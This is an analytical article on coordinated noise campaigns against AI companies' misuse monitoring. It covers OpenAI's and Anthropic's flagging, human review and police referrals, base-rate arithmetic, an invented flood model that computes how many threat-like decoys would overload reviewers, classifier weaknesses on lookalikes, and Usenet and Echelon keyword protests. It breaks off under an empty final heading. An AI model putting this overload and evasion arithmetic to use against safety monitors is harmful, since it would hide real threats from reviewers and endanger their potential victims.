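# Collective obfuscation campaigns against AI misuse monitoring

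## How AI misuse monitoring works and what a noise campaign targets

AI companies use automated and human checks, known as misuse monitoring, to look for harmful use of their services. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, both scan what users write and upload for signs of planned violence, child sexual abuse and other activity that their rules forbid. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so software does the first sorting and trained staff then read cases it flags. The companies close some users' accounts and report a small number of users to the police.

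A noise campaign is a coordinated effort by many people to trigger a monitoring or reporting system with material that reflects no real misuse. People who joined one against an AI company would presumably object to the scanning of private conversations and hope that many false alarms would make it too expensive or unreliable to continue. Their chances of success would depend first on which stage of the company's process had to handle the false alarms.

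### The path of one conversation

Suppose a ChatGPT user spends an evening writing about a former manager. The early messages are angry, but the user later writes "I could kill him", uploads a photograph of the office, and finally asks when the building empties. OpenAI's statement *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) is the most detailed public account of what may happen next. It lists the automated tools without giving their order or relative weight, so the sequence below runs from the simplest to the most complex.

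A blocklist is a list of words, phrases or other items that the company treats as warning signs. Software compares the user's text with the list, and a match produces a flag, which is an automated mark that a message, conversation or account may break the rules. "I could kill him" might well match, and it would also match in a draft of a crime novel, because the list contains only strings of characters, with no information about who is writing or why.

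The photograph goes through a different check. Hash-matching software computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of an uploaded file and compares it with the hashes of files already identified as illegal, mostly images of child sexual abuse. An ordinary picture of an office matches nothing, so the check ends there. Hash matching has a narrow scope and rarely errs. This matters for noise because normally only a copy of an illegal file sets it off.

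To judge what content means, the company needs a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort content into categories such as harmful and harmless. The classifier typically produces a score, and the company flags content that scores above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more real misuse but also flags more harmless users, such as novelists, historians and people who are upset. OpenAI also detects misuse with reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering.

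Some risks appear only across several messages. A question about a building's closing time, for example, is unremarkable unless it follows a threat. OpenAI therefore analyses behaviour as well as content, and looks for patterns within long conversations and between separate ones. It also tries to recognise people it has banned who return under new accounts.

A flagged conversation then goes to a human reviewer, who sees the flagged passage, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses human review because automated systems may pick up a signal of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. The reviewer can find a violation, pass the case on for closer examination, or dismiss it as low risk. In the invented case, the reviewer might learn from earlier messages that the user has spent three weeks plotting a thriller, or might find no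 such context.

If the reviewer finds a serious violation, OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Anthropic's measures include warnings, suspensions and permanent bans. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes two milder measures that OpenAI announced in October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user appears fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several chats end this way.

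The last step is the referral, a company's own decision to report a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI investigates only some cases in depth. In these, staff assess the risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not specified a target, a means and a time.

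An additional software scan costs the company very little, but an additional case takes a trained reviewer minutes, and an investigation takes longer still. Review capacity, the number of flagged cases that human reviewers can read in a given time, is therefore the scarce resource and the natural target of a noise campaign. OpenAI has not disclosed its review capacity. The closest it has come is an August 2025 post that described the reviewers of violent cases as "a small team". ChatGPT's monitoring has changed since then, and the team may have grown.

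### How to count the errors

Any system that sorts conversations into suspicious and unsuspicious will flag some harmless conversations and miss some harmful ones. The table below illustrates the standard measures of these errors, using invented counts for a company that scans one million conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real misuse | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
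| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real misuse, here 1,000 in a million, or 0.1 per cent. Recall is the share of real misuse that the system flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, here 9,990 of 999,000, or 1 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real misuse, here 900 of 10,890, or about 8 per cent.

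The last figure often surprises readers new to these measures, because the recall and the false positive rate look good. It follows from the base rate. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so a 1 per cent error rate among the harmless ones produces eleven times as many flags as real misuse does. A reviewer at this company would spend most of the working day on false alarms even before a protest began.

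A decoy is a single message, search or report that someone sends as part of obfuscation. It counts as a harmless conversation in the table. If the monitor flags it, it adds one to the 9,990 flagged harmless conversations and nothing to the 900 flagged cases of misuse, so precision falls and the reviewers' queue grows.

"Misuse" can refer to a text that breaks the rules or to a person who intends harm. OpenAI's usage policies restrict threats as such, as well as attempts to circumvent the company's safeguards. A flag on a protester's mock threat would therefore be a false alarm if it led to a police referral, but quite possibly correct if it led to a ban. Participants in a noise campaign could lose their accounts even if the company applied its own rules correctly.

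### What the companies disclose

Published figures cover the end of the process, when accounts are banned, much better than the middle. According to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. This total covers more than misuse as the table defines it, because Anthropic bans accounts for harmful use, for breaches of its consumer and commercial terms, and for use from regions where it does not offer its service. Anthropic does not break down the total by reason or say how many of the bans a person reviewed.

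In the same half-year Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11 per cent of appeals therefore succeeded, equivalent to roughly 0.4 per cent of all bans. Neither percentage is a false positive rate, because calculating that rate requires the number of harmless accounts, including those the company left alone. Many wrongly banned users may also open an account with a competitor instead of appealing, and some successful appeals may concern bans from an earlier period. Still, a system of this size reverses tens of thousands of bans in ordinary conditions. Appeals also form a second queue, with some 2,200 arriving a day, and a campaign that led to many bans would lengthen it.

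Child safety has the most detailed numbers because US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that reviews them and passes them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. OpenAI said in its report for the first half of 2025 that it may file several reports about one user or item, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports, so the figure is not a count of offenders.

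Anthropic's corresponding total is 15,079. It attributes 12,614 of these reports, about 84 per cent, to hash matching, 2,018 to a classifier that looks for material not yet in any database, and 193 to other conduct such as grooming. It does not explain the remaining 254. Hash matching is a poor target for a noise campaign because participants would have to send actual abuse images, which is a grave crime and not a plausible tactic for a protest against surveillance. Monitoring of text about violence is a better target because there is no database of known threats to compare the text against, so classifiers and people have to judge it.

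The only recent aggregate figure for violence comes from OpenAI. *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, which the company posted on 30 October 2026, reported over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. That is a little more than two a day, or about one for every 4.5 million weekly users if the February user figure still held. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, how the number compares with earlier quarters, or how many conversations they were drawn from. Without the numbers of flags and confirmed threats, nobody outside the company can calculate precision at any stage.

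The post linked to two news reports to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. One of them, in Rijo's summary, concerned a Brazilian farmer. The authorities accused him of discussing a plan, over two months, to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man was detained for 54 days, then released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his queries, without ChatGPT's replies. If the lawyer is right, the police had less context than a company reviewer would have had.

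OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has not committed to publishing the number of bans or automatically ended chats.

Referrals differ from government requests for user data, in which an authority already has an interest in the user. OpenAI counted 620 requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. A referral starts with suspicion raised by the company's own monitoring, so false alarms could influence referrals.

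### Two cases at the threshold

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, before taking her own life, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's earlier handling of her account in a letter of 26 February to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether the case warranted a referral. They found a violation, and OpenAI banned the account. They did not find credible and imminent planning, the threshold for a referral at the time, and the company did not contact the police.

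The attacker also had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for recognising returning violators had missed it, and the company found it only after her name became public.

Several months before the letter, OpenAI had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement and loosened its criteria to cover users who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the newer protocol. She also promised that it would periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for the failure to alert the police.

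The automated detection of the first account worked, and so did the reviewers' first decision. In hindsight, the step that failed was a judgement about ambiguous text. It is harder to tell how bad that judgement was at the time, because OpenAI has not disclosed how many similar banned accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. A looser threshold brings more such people to the attention of the police and relies more on human reading of ambiguous violent language, which is what a noise campaign would supply.

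In the second case, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Investigators wrote in the arrest report that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, that her statements went to a human review team because of their severity, and that this team reported them (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). Deputies arrested the woman at home. The local broadcaster WINK News reported the arrest on 30 September, and the technology press covered it on 5 October. She faces a second-degree felony charge under a state law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

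According to the sheriff, she later said that she uses AI like a diary. The court will have to weigh that explanation, and the charge does not prove what she intended. The case moved quickly, with only four days between the first message and the charge. A long queue at the review stage would have lengthened that interval. The description of Anthropic's procedure comes from investigators, and Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case by early October, so the description warrants some caution.

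Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two referrals by Anthropic within six weeks, including one about a user in San Francisco who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa criticised the lack of a published threshold for either referral. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share personal data when it believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, but does not specify which statements by users will lead it to act.

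### The reaction of August 2025

Many users learned of OpenAI's police referrals from a few sentences in a long post about mental health, *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). OpenAI wrote that it sent the conversations of users who were planning to harm others to human reviewers, and that it might refer a case to the police if the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Gizmodo noted that the post appeared amid press coverage of violent incidents with reported links to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut.

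The people quoted in Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* were angry. Several feared that armed police would make a mental health crisis worse. Others expected the scanning to expand under government pressure, and one recalled Edward Snowden's disclosures about technology companies' cooperation with US intelligence. A public defender worried about lawyers, who often write about crimes for work and owe their clients confidentiality. Critics also saw a contradiction, because Altman had recently argued that conversations with ChatGPT deserve the kind of privacy people have with a therapist, lawyer or doctor.

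Not everyone objected. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the free speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, called the policy a predictable result of the lawsuits and press campaigns that had blamed OpenAI for the acts of unwell people. The article collects striking remarks from social media and a few professionals, so it cannot show how widespread the anger was among ChatGPT's users.

Al-Sibai also raised a question about deliberate false alarms. Swatting is making a false emergency report so that armed police raid someone else's home. A swatter could pose as the intended victim, type violent threats into ChatGPT and wait for OpenAI to make the report. One person could do this to one victim without wanting to weaken the monitoring, since the trick depends on the monitoring working as designed. OpenAI had not replied to her questions when the article appeared.

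### Noise and other forms of resistance

People who resent the scanning can resist it in several ways. One family of methods is usually called obfuscation, a term from Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum's book *Obfuscation* (2015). The book defines it as deliberately adding ambiguous, confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance or data collection. The watcher still receives the true information, but the added material makes it harder to find or trust.

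Someone who hides from monitoring, by keeping a conversation off the company's servers or writing under an untraceable name, only withholds information. A boycott also removes information, but more openly. Users leave and the company loses their fees, while monitoring continues for everyone who remains. In the terms of the table above, a boycott by ordinary users removes harmless conversations, most of which would never have been flagged. Training data poisoning adds misleading material, as a noise campaign does. However, poisoning targets the data developers use to build later models, while a noise campaign targets the monitoring of a service in use.

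People can use obfuscation alone and for their own benefit, for example by running random searches to make it harder for an advertiser to infer their tastes. In a noise campaign, people act together, mainly to use up the monitoring system's capacity or discredit its alarms for the benefit of everyone it monitors, rather than to protect their own records. They may well expose themselves to more scrutiny than if they had kept quiet. Against an AI company, their decoys would have to pass the automated stages as apparent misuse and reach the more expensive human reviewers. The automatic ending of chats and pausing of accounts that OpenAI announced in October 2026 may reduce the number of decoys that get that far, though OpenAI has not said whether chats ended this way also go to a reviewer.

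Two searches, running up to December 2026, found no documented mass noise campaign by users against an AI company's misuse monitoring. The anger of August 2025 led to criticism and mockery, but nobody quoted in Al-Sibai's article proposed flooding the reviewers. The absence of reports is weak evidence that no small or short-lived attempts took place. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures above don't include the number of flags, so a few hundred people could have tried the tactic without leaving a public trace. A campaign large enough to disrupt the monitoring would have needed to recruit openly, which would have been much harder to overlook.

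## The arithmetic of flooding a monitoring system

No mass noise campaign against an AI company is on record, so nobody can measure the damage one would do. Arithmetic can still show which quantities would decide the outcome and how large they would have to be.

### From error rates to precision

Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Among N conversations, bN are real misuse, and the system flags rbN of them. The remaining (1 − b)N are harmless, and the system flags f(1 − b)N of those. When real flags are divided by all flags, N cancels out:

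precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, which here converts the chance that misuse produces a flag into the chance that a flag indicates misuse. For the invented company in the earlier table, it gives 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8 per cent, the same result as counting the cases.

The rule can also be written in terms of ratios, which suits systems with several stages. The ratio of real to false flags equals the ratio of real threats to harmless conversations multiplied by the likelihood ratio, r/f. If one conversation in a million is a real threat, a check with a likelihood ratio of 900 still produces about 1,100 false flags for each real one.

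Software that watches computer networks for break-ins faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false positive rate, 58 per cent of alarms would be real if the detector caught only 70 per cent of intrusions. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system more than the ability to recognise intrusions does.

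A security officer who gets 100 false alarms and two real ones a day might have time to check them all, but Axelsson expected that "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He extrapolated this from studies of power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection. He also assumed the base rate.

Later measurements support the statistical part of Axelsson's warning. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), analysed 115 million alerts from the security team of an American supercomputing centre. The team had nine members, and its network monitor produced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01 per cent of these were linked to successful attacks. Roughly half were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. A close equivalent in a chatbot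 would be a threat written for a novel. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, likewise concluded that the warning still applies.

### An invented flood

Suppose that an AI company handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 contain real threats. These figures, and those that follow, are invented. An inexpensive first check flags 90 per cent of the real threats and 0.1 per cent of the harmless conversations. That is 90 real threats and about 100,000 false alarms, far too many for people to read. A second, more careful check therefore examines every flagged conversation. It keeps 90 per cent of the real threats and 0.1 per cent of the false alarms, which leaves 81 real threats and about 100 false alarms. The company's reviewers can read 500 cases a day, so they can read all 181.

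Then 50,000 people begin sending five decoys each per day. The first check flags 80 per cent of these 250,000 decoys, which adds 200,000 flags and triples the total to about 300,090. The effect on reviewers depends on the share of flagged decoys that the second check lets through.

| | Ordinary day | Flood, 0.1% of flagged decoys pass | Flood, 2% of flagged decoys pass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flags after first check | 100,090 | 300,090 | 300,090 |
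| Cases for reviewers | 181 | 381 | 4,181 |
| Real threats among those cases | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Precision of the reviewers' queue | 45% | 21% | 2% |
| Real threats that reviewers read | 81 | 81 | about 10 |

At a pass rate of 2 per cent, 4,000 decoys reach the reviewers. If they read 500 of the 4,181 cases in random order, they see 12 per cent of the queue and therefore about 10 of the 81 real threats. At a pass rate of 0.1 per cent, 200 decoys get through and the queue falls to 381 cases. The reviewers can read all of these, so they still see every real threat they would have seen without the decoys.

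The break-even point lies much closer to the harmless case than to the disastrous one. On an ordinary day the reviewers have room for 319 more cases, and 319 divided by 200,000 is about 0.16 per cent. In general:

critical pass rate = (review capacity − ordinary queue) / flagged decoys

Ten times as many participants would lower the critical rate to 0.016 per cent, and doubling the review capacity would raise it to 0.41 per cent.

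Decoys may well trigger the second check more often than ordinary false flags do. An ordinary false flag is usually an accident, such as an angry figure of speech, and a careful reading clears it up. Participants write decoys to resemble threats, so the features that set off the first check may also set off the second. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer defences, explains that the error rates of two checks multiply only if the checks err independently. In its example, an independent second check raises precision from 14 to 57 per cent. Two differently worded prompts to the same underlying model tend to fail on the same inputs, so the second prompt adds delay but little independent checking.

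### How lower precision turns into missed threats

Both versions of the flood immediately lowered precision. Neither changed the recall of the automated checks, which still passed 81 of the 100 real threats to the reviewers. In the severe version, however, the queue exceeded the review capacity, so effective recall (the share of real threats that a person reads) fell from 81 to about 10 per cent.

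The operator's response can also lower effective recall. A company facing 4,181 cases a day would probably not let its reviewers pick at random. It could instead raise the threshold of the second check. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the stricter setting keeps 60 per cent of the real flags, 0.2 per cent of the decoys and 0.01 per cent of the ordinary false flags. The reviewers then receive 54 real threats, 400 decoys and 10 other false alarms, and can read them all. An effective recall of 54 per cent is much better than 10 per cent, but the company now misses 27 real threats a day that it used to catch. It would also miss them on days with fewer protesters, unless it lowered the threshold again.

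Companies deliberately move such boundaries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would produce many false positives. It later retrained the classifier with more detailed rules, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85 per cent in its tests. The classifier sent blocked requests to a less capable model, so false positives inconvenienced users. A company can tolerate low precision for much longer when a flag triggers an automatic response like this than when it takes up a reviewer's time.

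### Keyword lists, classifiers and models that read whole conversations

A keyword list offers the least protection against a flood. It flags every decoy that contains a listed phrase, and the operator's main remedy, deleting the phrase, also loses the real cases it caught. An analyst interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) described an accidental example. "Drop table" is a command that deletes part of a database, so a security rule flagged the words as a possible attack. One customer apparently sold drop-leaf tables, and every sale set off the alarm. The analysts could not switch the rule off because it also covered real attacks.

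Narrower rules produce less noise but may miss variants. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules at security centres, found that rules matching a general characteristic of malicious behaviour significantly increased analysts' workload. Practitioners write such rules because they believe the rules cover more attacks.

A classifier can take the surrounding words into account, and the operator can adjust its threshold. However, its false positive rate depends on what people send. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested ways of detecting when users ask Google's Gemini model for help with cyberattacks. The six best classifiers wrongly flagged between 0.1 and 0.7 per cent of short, ordinary prompts. They wrongly flagged between 5 and 14 per cent of harmless security questions that superficially resembled attacks, such as a request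 to explain a well-known data breach.

That gap matters because decoys would be harmless lookalikes. In setting their thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted an error on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as an error on a harmless lookalike. This is sensible while lookalikes are rare, but a noise campaign would make them common, and thresholds tuned for normal conditions would then give too little weight to errors on them.

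A model that processes the whole conversation is most likely to detect that a threat is part of a thriller, or that a user has announced a protest, but more text does not guarantee a better judgement. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, wrongly flagged about 20 per cent of long exchanges about security that never became malicious. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged about 13 per cent. The test set seems to have included only about 60 such exchanges, and Google has since released much stronger models, so these figures are a poor guide to current performance.

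Newer safeguards also combine checks that take little compute with more careful ones, and have very low error rates in normal use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic system in which light classifiers screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to stronger ones that take account of the conversation. The system refused 0.05 per cent of production traffic. That rate is a poor guide to how it would perform in a flood, since ordinary traffic contains few messages written to look like misuse.

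### Unknown rates, cheap review and growing backlogs

The example's inputs are invented, and AI companies do not publish the corresponding rates. Modest changes to the inputs can reverse the result. If the second check passed 0.4 per cent of ordinary false flags to reviewers instead of 0.1, they would already have 481 cases on a normal day, and a decoy pass rate of 0.01 per cent would be enough to overload them. The flood would do less damage if the first check flagged only 14 per cent of the decoys, the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged short security lookalikes. Even if 2 per cent of those passed the second check, the queue would be 881 cases, and reviewers reading at random would reach about 46 of the 81 real threats.

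Cheap AI review changes the arithmetic more than any of these adjustments. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of AI screening for web attacks, estimated that a service with ten million short requests a day would pay $93,000 or $614,000 a year, depending on the model, to have AI examine all of them. If the cheaper model passed one request in a thousand to a second stage, that stage would become the larger expense once each examination cost more than about three cents, and a human review costs far more than that.

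In the flood example, suppose that the second check costs one cent per conversation and a human review takes ten minutes. The 200,000 extra flags then cost the company $2,000 a day in computing, and the 4,000 decoys that pass at the higher rate take reviewers about 667 hours. The company therefore has a strong incentive to spend more on the AI stage, even if that means having the AI read each flagged conversation several times.

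Companies already work this way to some extent. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that, in areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out relevant content and a reasoning model then examines it. Safety reasoning used as much as 16 per cent of total computing power in some launches. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its two-stage system adds only about 1 per cent more computation. These systems mainly decide what a model may answer, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much computation a system that looks for people to report would need.

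More AI review would shift the bottleneck to the staff who investigate the remaining cases, consult experts and decide on referrals. If the company let the AI dismiss cases on its own, the number of reviewers would matter less, but the threats the AI missed would matter more because no person would look at them. Protesters would then have to get enough false alarms past the AI to fill the remaining human queue, which is harder than setting off a keyword list.

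A longer flood helps the protesters because unread cases accumulate. The daily figures in the table assume that each morning starts with an empty queue, but one day of the severe flood leaves 3,681 cases unread. Reviewers have room for 319 extra cases a day, so they need almost 12 days to clear them. After a week of flooding, they need about 81 days, unless the company hires more people, improves the second check or discards the backlog.

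The order in which reviewers read cases determines which threats wait longest. If they take the oldest cases first, a real threat that arrives the day after a one-day flood waits about a week. If they take the newest first, they keep up with new threats, but the 71 real ones left over from the flood may wait almost two weeks. The Florida case took less than a week from first message to charge, and a week's delay could make a referral useless if the user meant to act soon.

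Some delay can be useful in other kinds of security work. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) starts from the same base-rate problem, in which acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector pointless. It proposes policies based on waiting times as a compromise. Waiting may be reasonable when further behaviour will show whether a computer user is an intruder, but it is harder to defend when a threat to someone's life appears imminent.

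### Alert fatigue

The arithmetic so far holds reviewers' speed and accuracy constant, but security analysts have long complained that a stream of false alarms affects both. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines this alert fatigue as the state in which at least one of three quantities exceeds what the organisation can tolerate: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the false positive rate, and the decline in analysts' accuracy during a shift. A flood would raise the false positive rate immediately, and the share of uninvestigated alerts once the queue outgrew the review capacity.

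One of the 21 security practitioners interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues said that 99 per cent of alarms were false, and that the team still had to look at them. Interviewees found the checking tedious and lost respect for tools that gave no reason for an alarm. They said that many of these "false" alarms were benign triggers, and that knowing the customer helped to dismiss them quickly. One analyst, for example, had learned that an absence of network traffic on a Friday could reflect working hours in Dubai. The interviews covered seven security centres, mostly in Britain, and did not measure how many real attacks the analysts missed.

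*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) measured the performance of 52 volunteers, recruited at an American university, as they judged simulated alarms about logins from two distant places. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86 per cent were false for the other. The group with more false alarms took about 40 per cent longer over the task. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in the share of true alarms they recognised, with medians of 83 and 86 per cent.

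The groups differed most in precision, the share of escalated alarms that were real. The median was 80 per cent in the first group and 33 per cent in the second. Most of this fall follows from Bayes' rule and need not reflect worse judgement. The second group saw so few true alarms that its precision would have dropped to about 39 per cent even if it had made errors at the first group's rates. Both groups made the right decision about three-quarters of the time. The cause makes little difference to a person under suspicion, since a larger share of escalated cases would concern people who had done nothing wrong.

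The slower pace could create a small backlog even in the milder version of the invented flood, where nothing was supposed to be lost. False alarms in that version rise from 55 to 79 per cent of the reviewers' queue, a change comparable to the difference between the two groups in the experiment. The first group averaged 15.6 seconds per alarm and the second 21.4. If the company's reviewers slowed down in the same proportion, they could read about 364 cases a day instead of 500, which is fewer than the 381 in the queue. Volunteers who judge login records in seconds are an uncertain guide to trained staff who read conversations for minutes, so this calculation is a reason to allow some margin in the capacity estimate, not a forecast.

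An hour in a computer room also does not reproduce months of work. The experiment found no loss of detection, but its paper cites a study of phishing emails by Sawyer and Hancock (2018) in which people missed more attacks as attacks became rarer. The effect appeared when 99 per cent of the signals were false. In the severe flood, about 98 per cent of the reviewers' cases would be false alarms, which is close enough to make some loss of attention plausible.

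Overloaded teams also change how they work. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who suppress whole classes of alerts, skim by severity or rely too heavily on a tool's score. Each habit is like unofficially raising the threshold, and management may not know how much recall has been lost. The best-known cautionary case is the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. Target's new detection software flagged the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the company's security centre in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the alarm, but their evidence does not establish why they failed to act.

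## Keyword protests against state surveillance, 1999 to 2013

Internet users tried to overwhelm surveillance systems with false alarms long before AI companies began to scan conversations. Their usual target was the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. They believed that its computers searched messages for alarming words, so they usually added such words to ordinary messages.

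### Trigger words on Usenet and in Emacs

Some users of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, ended their posts with words such as "Uzi", "cocaine" and "assassination". They hoped to confuse and overload an NSA program that supposedly read the whole network. According to the entry *NSA line eater* in the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, most hackers thought the program was a myth, but many believed in acting as though it existed, just in case. The entry calls the tactic "probably futile". A later edition treats the surveillance as real but keeps that verdict.

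The text editor Emacs, which many programmers also used for email, automated the habit with its "spook" command, which adds a line of randomly chosen, subversive-sounding keywords to an outgoing message. An early copy of the code from GNU (1987), the free software project behind Emacs, is dated May 1987. The reasoning in an older manual, under the heading *Distracting the NSA*, was that if lots of people added suspicious words, the agency would be so busy with spurious input that it would have to give up reading it all. The current manual lists the command under *Mail Amusements* and says that it "at least amuses some people".

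In a message from October 1999, Ted Byfield recalled the habit of adding surveillance keywords to emails as "spook fodder". The message appears in Hack Story's *Jam Echelon Day*, a collection of posts about the later protest. Byfield wrote that Tim May, a well-known writer on cryptography, had kept a block of these words in his email signature for at least seven years. Nobody organised the habit, set a date for it or counted the participants. Its effect on the NSA is unknown, and it drew little attention from people who weren't already in on the joke.

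### Jam Echelon Day, 21 October 1999

By the late 1990s, journalists and reports to the European Parliament were describing a suspected surveillance system called Echelon, a network of satellites and listening stations that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand used to intercept phone calls, faxes and emails. *Spy in the sky?* (Balint, 1999), published in the San Diego Union-Tribune, reported that the NSA would neither confirm nor deny that Echelon existed.

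In January 1999 someone proposed on the Cypherpunks mailing list, a forum on cryptography and privacy, that everyone start feeding Echelon annoyance messages. Anonymous (1999), in *Suggestion for Public Echelon counter-measures*, replied that the idea was old and had two weaknesses. The agencies could change Echelon to ignore the messages, so a flood would work only if it was very large and computers could not tell the decoys from the messages the agencies wanted. The plan also assumed that millions of people would join, which seemed "kinda absurd". These weaknesses correspond to the share of decoys that pass the later checks and the number of participants in the invented flood above. The writer thought it might be better to encrypt messages, which would deprive the system of real alarms, or to end the surveillance by political means, though neither would be easy.

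The call for a day of action came eight months later. Robert Kemp, an activist from Michigan, said that he wrote it and posted it in hundreds of internet forums. On 29 September, a list editor who used the name mea culpa (1999) passed it on in *Global JAM ECHELON Day* to readers interested in computer security. The call asked people everywhere to send at least one email with at least 50 keywords on 21 October. They did not need to know which words Echelon used, because "revolution", "manifesto" and "revolt" were safe guesses. They did not need to write sentences either, since the computers supposedly only looked for certain words.

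The call also warned that people who regularly sent such words might be marked for "hands-on" monitoring by humans. Kemp therefore imagined much the same process as AI companies use today, in which software flags messages for human review. He hoped to jam the system "at least temporarily". He chose 21 October because activists had planned Stop Police Brutality Day for the next day, and he expected emails about it to escape scrutiny if the eavesdroppers were still busy with the decoys. The idea of a backlog was sound in principle, but it depended on the software passing large numbers of decoys to human reviewers, which a list of 50 unconnected words was unlikely to achieve.

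Anyone could join the protest, and its anonymous organisers had little control over its publicity. On 6 October Wired News linked it to the American Justice Federation, led by the lawyer Linda Thompson, and gave the date as 18 October. The organisers accused the federation of sabotage. Thompson replied that she had told the reporter in writing that she had never heard of a Jam Echelon Day, and she suspected someone was trying to discredit the protest by associating it with militias. Wired corrected the story, but the technology site The Register also repeated a rumour that the protest was Thompson's idea, and mentioned her group's alleged ties to paramilitaries.

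By the day of the protest, the campaign had lowered expectations on its website. Farber (1999) circulated the site's text in *Today, Oct 21, 1999 is "Jam Echelon Day"*. In it, the campaign called jamming the system a "lofty and likely unattainable" goal but argued that signaling displeasure was better than passively accepting surveillance. The site linked to encryption software and generated mock secret memos about plutonium and defectors for people to send.

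### Forecasts and what followed

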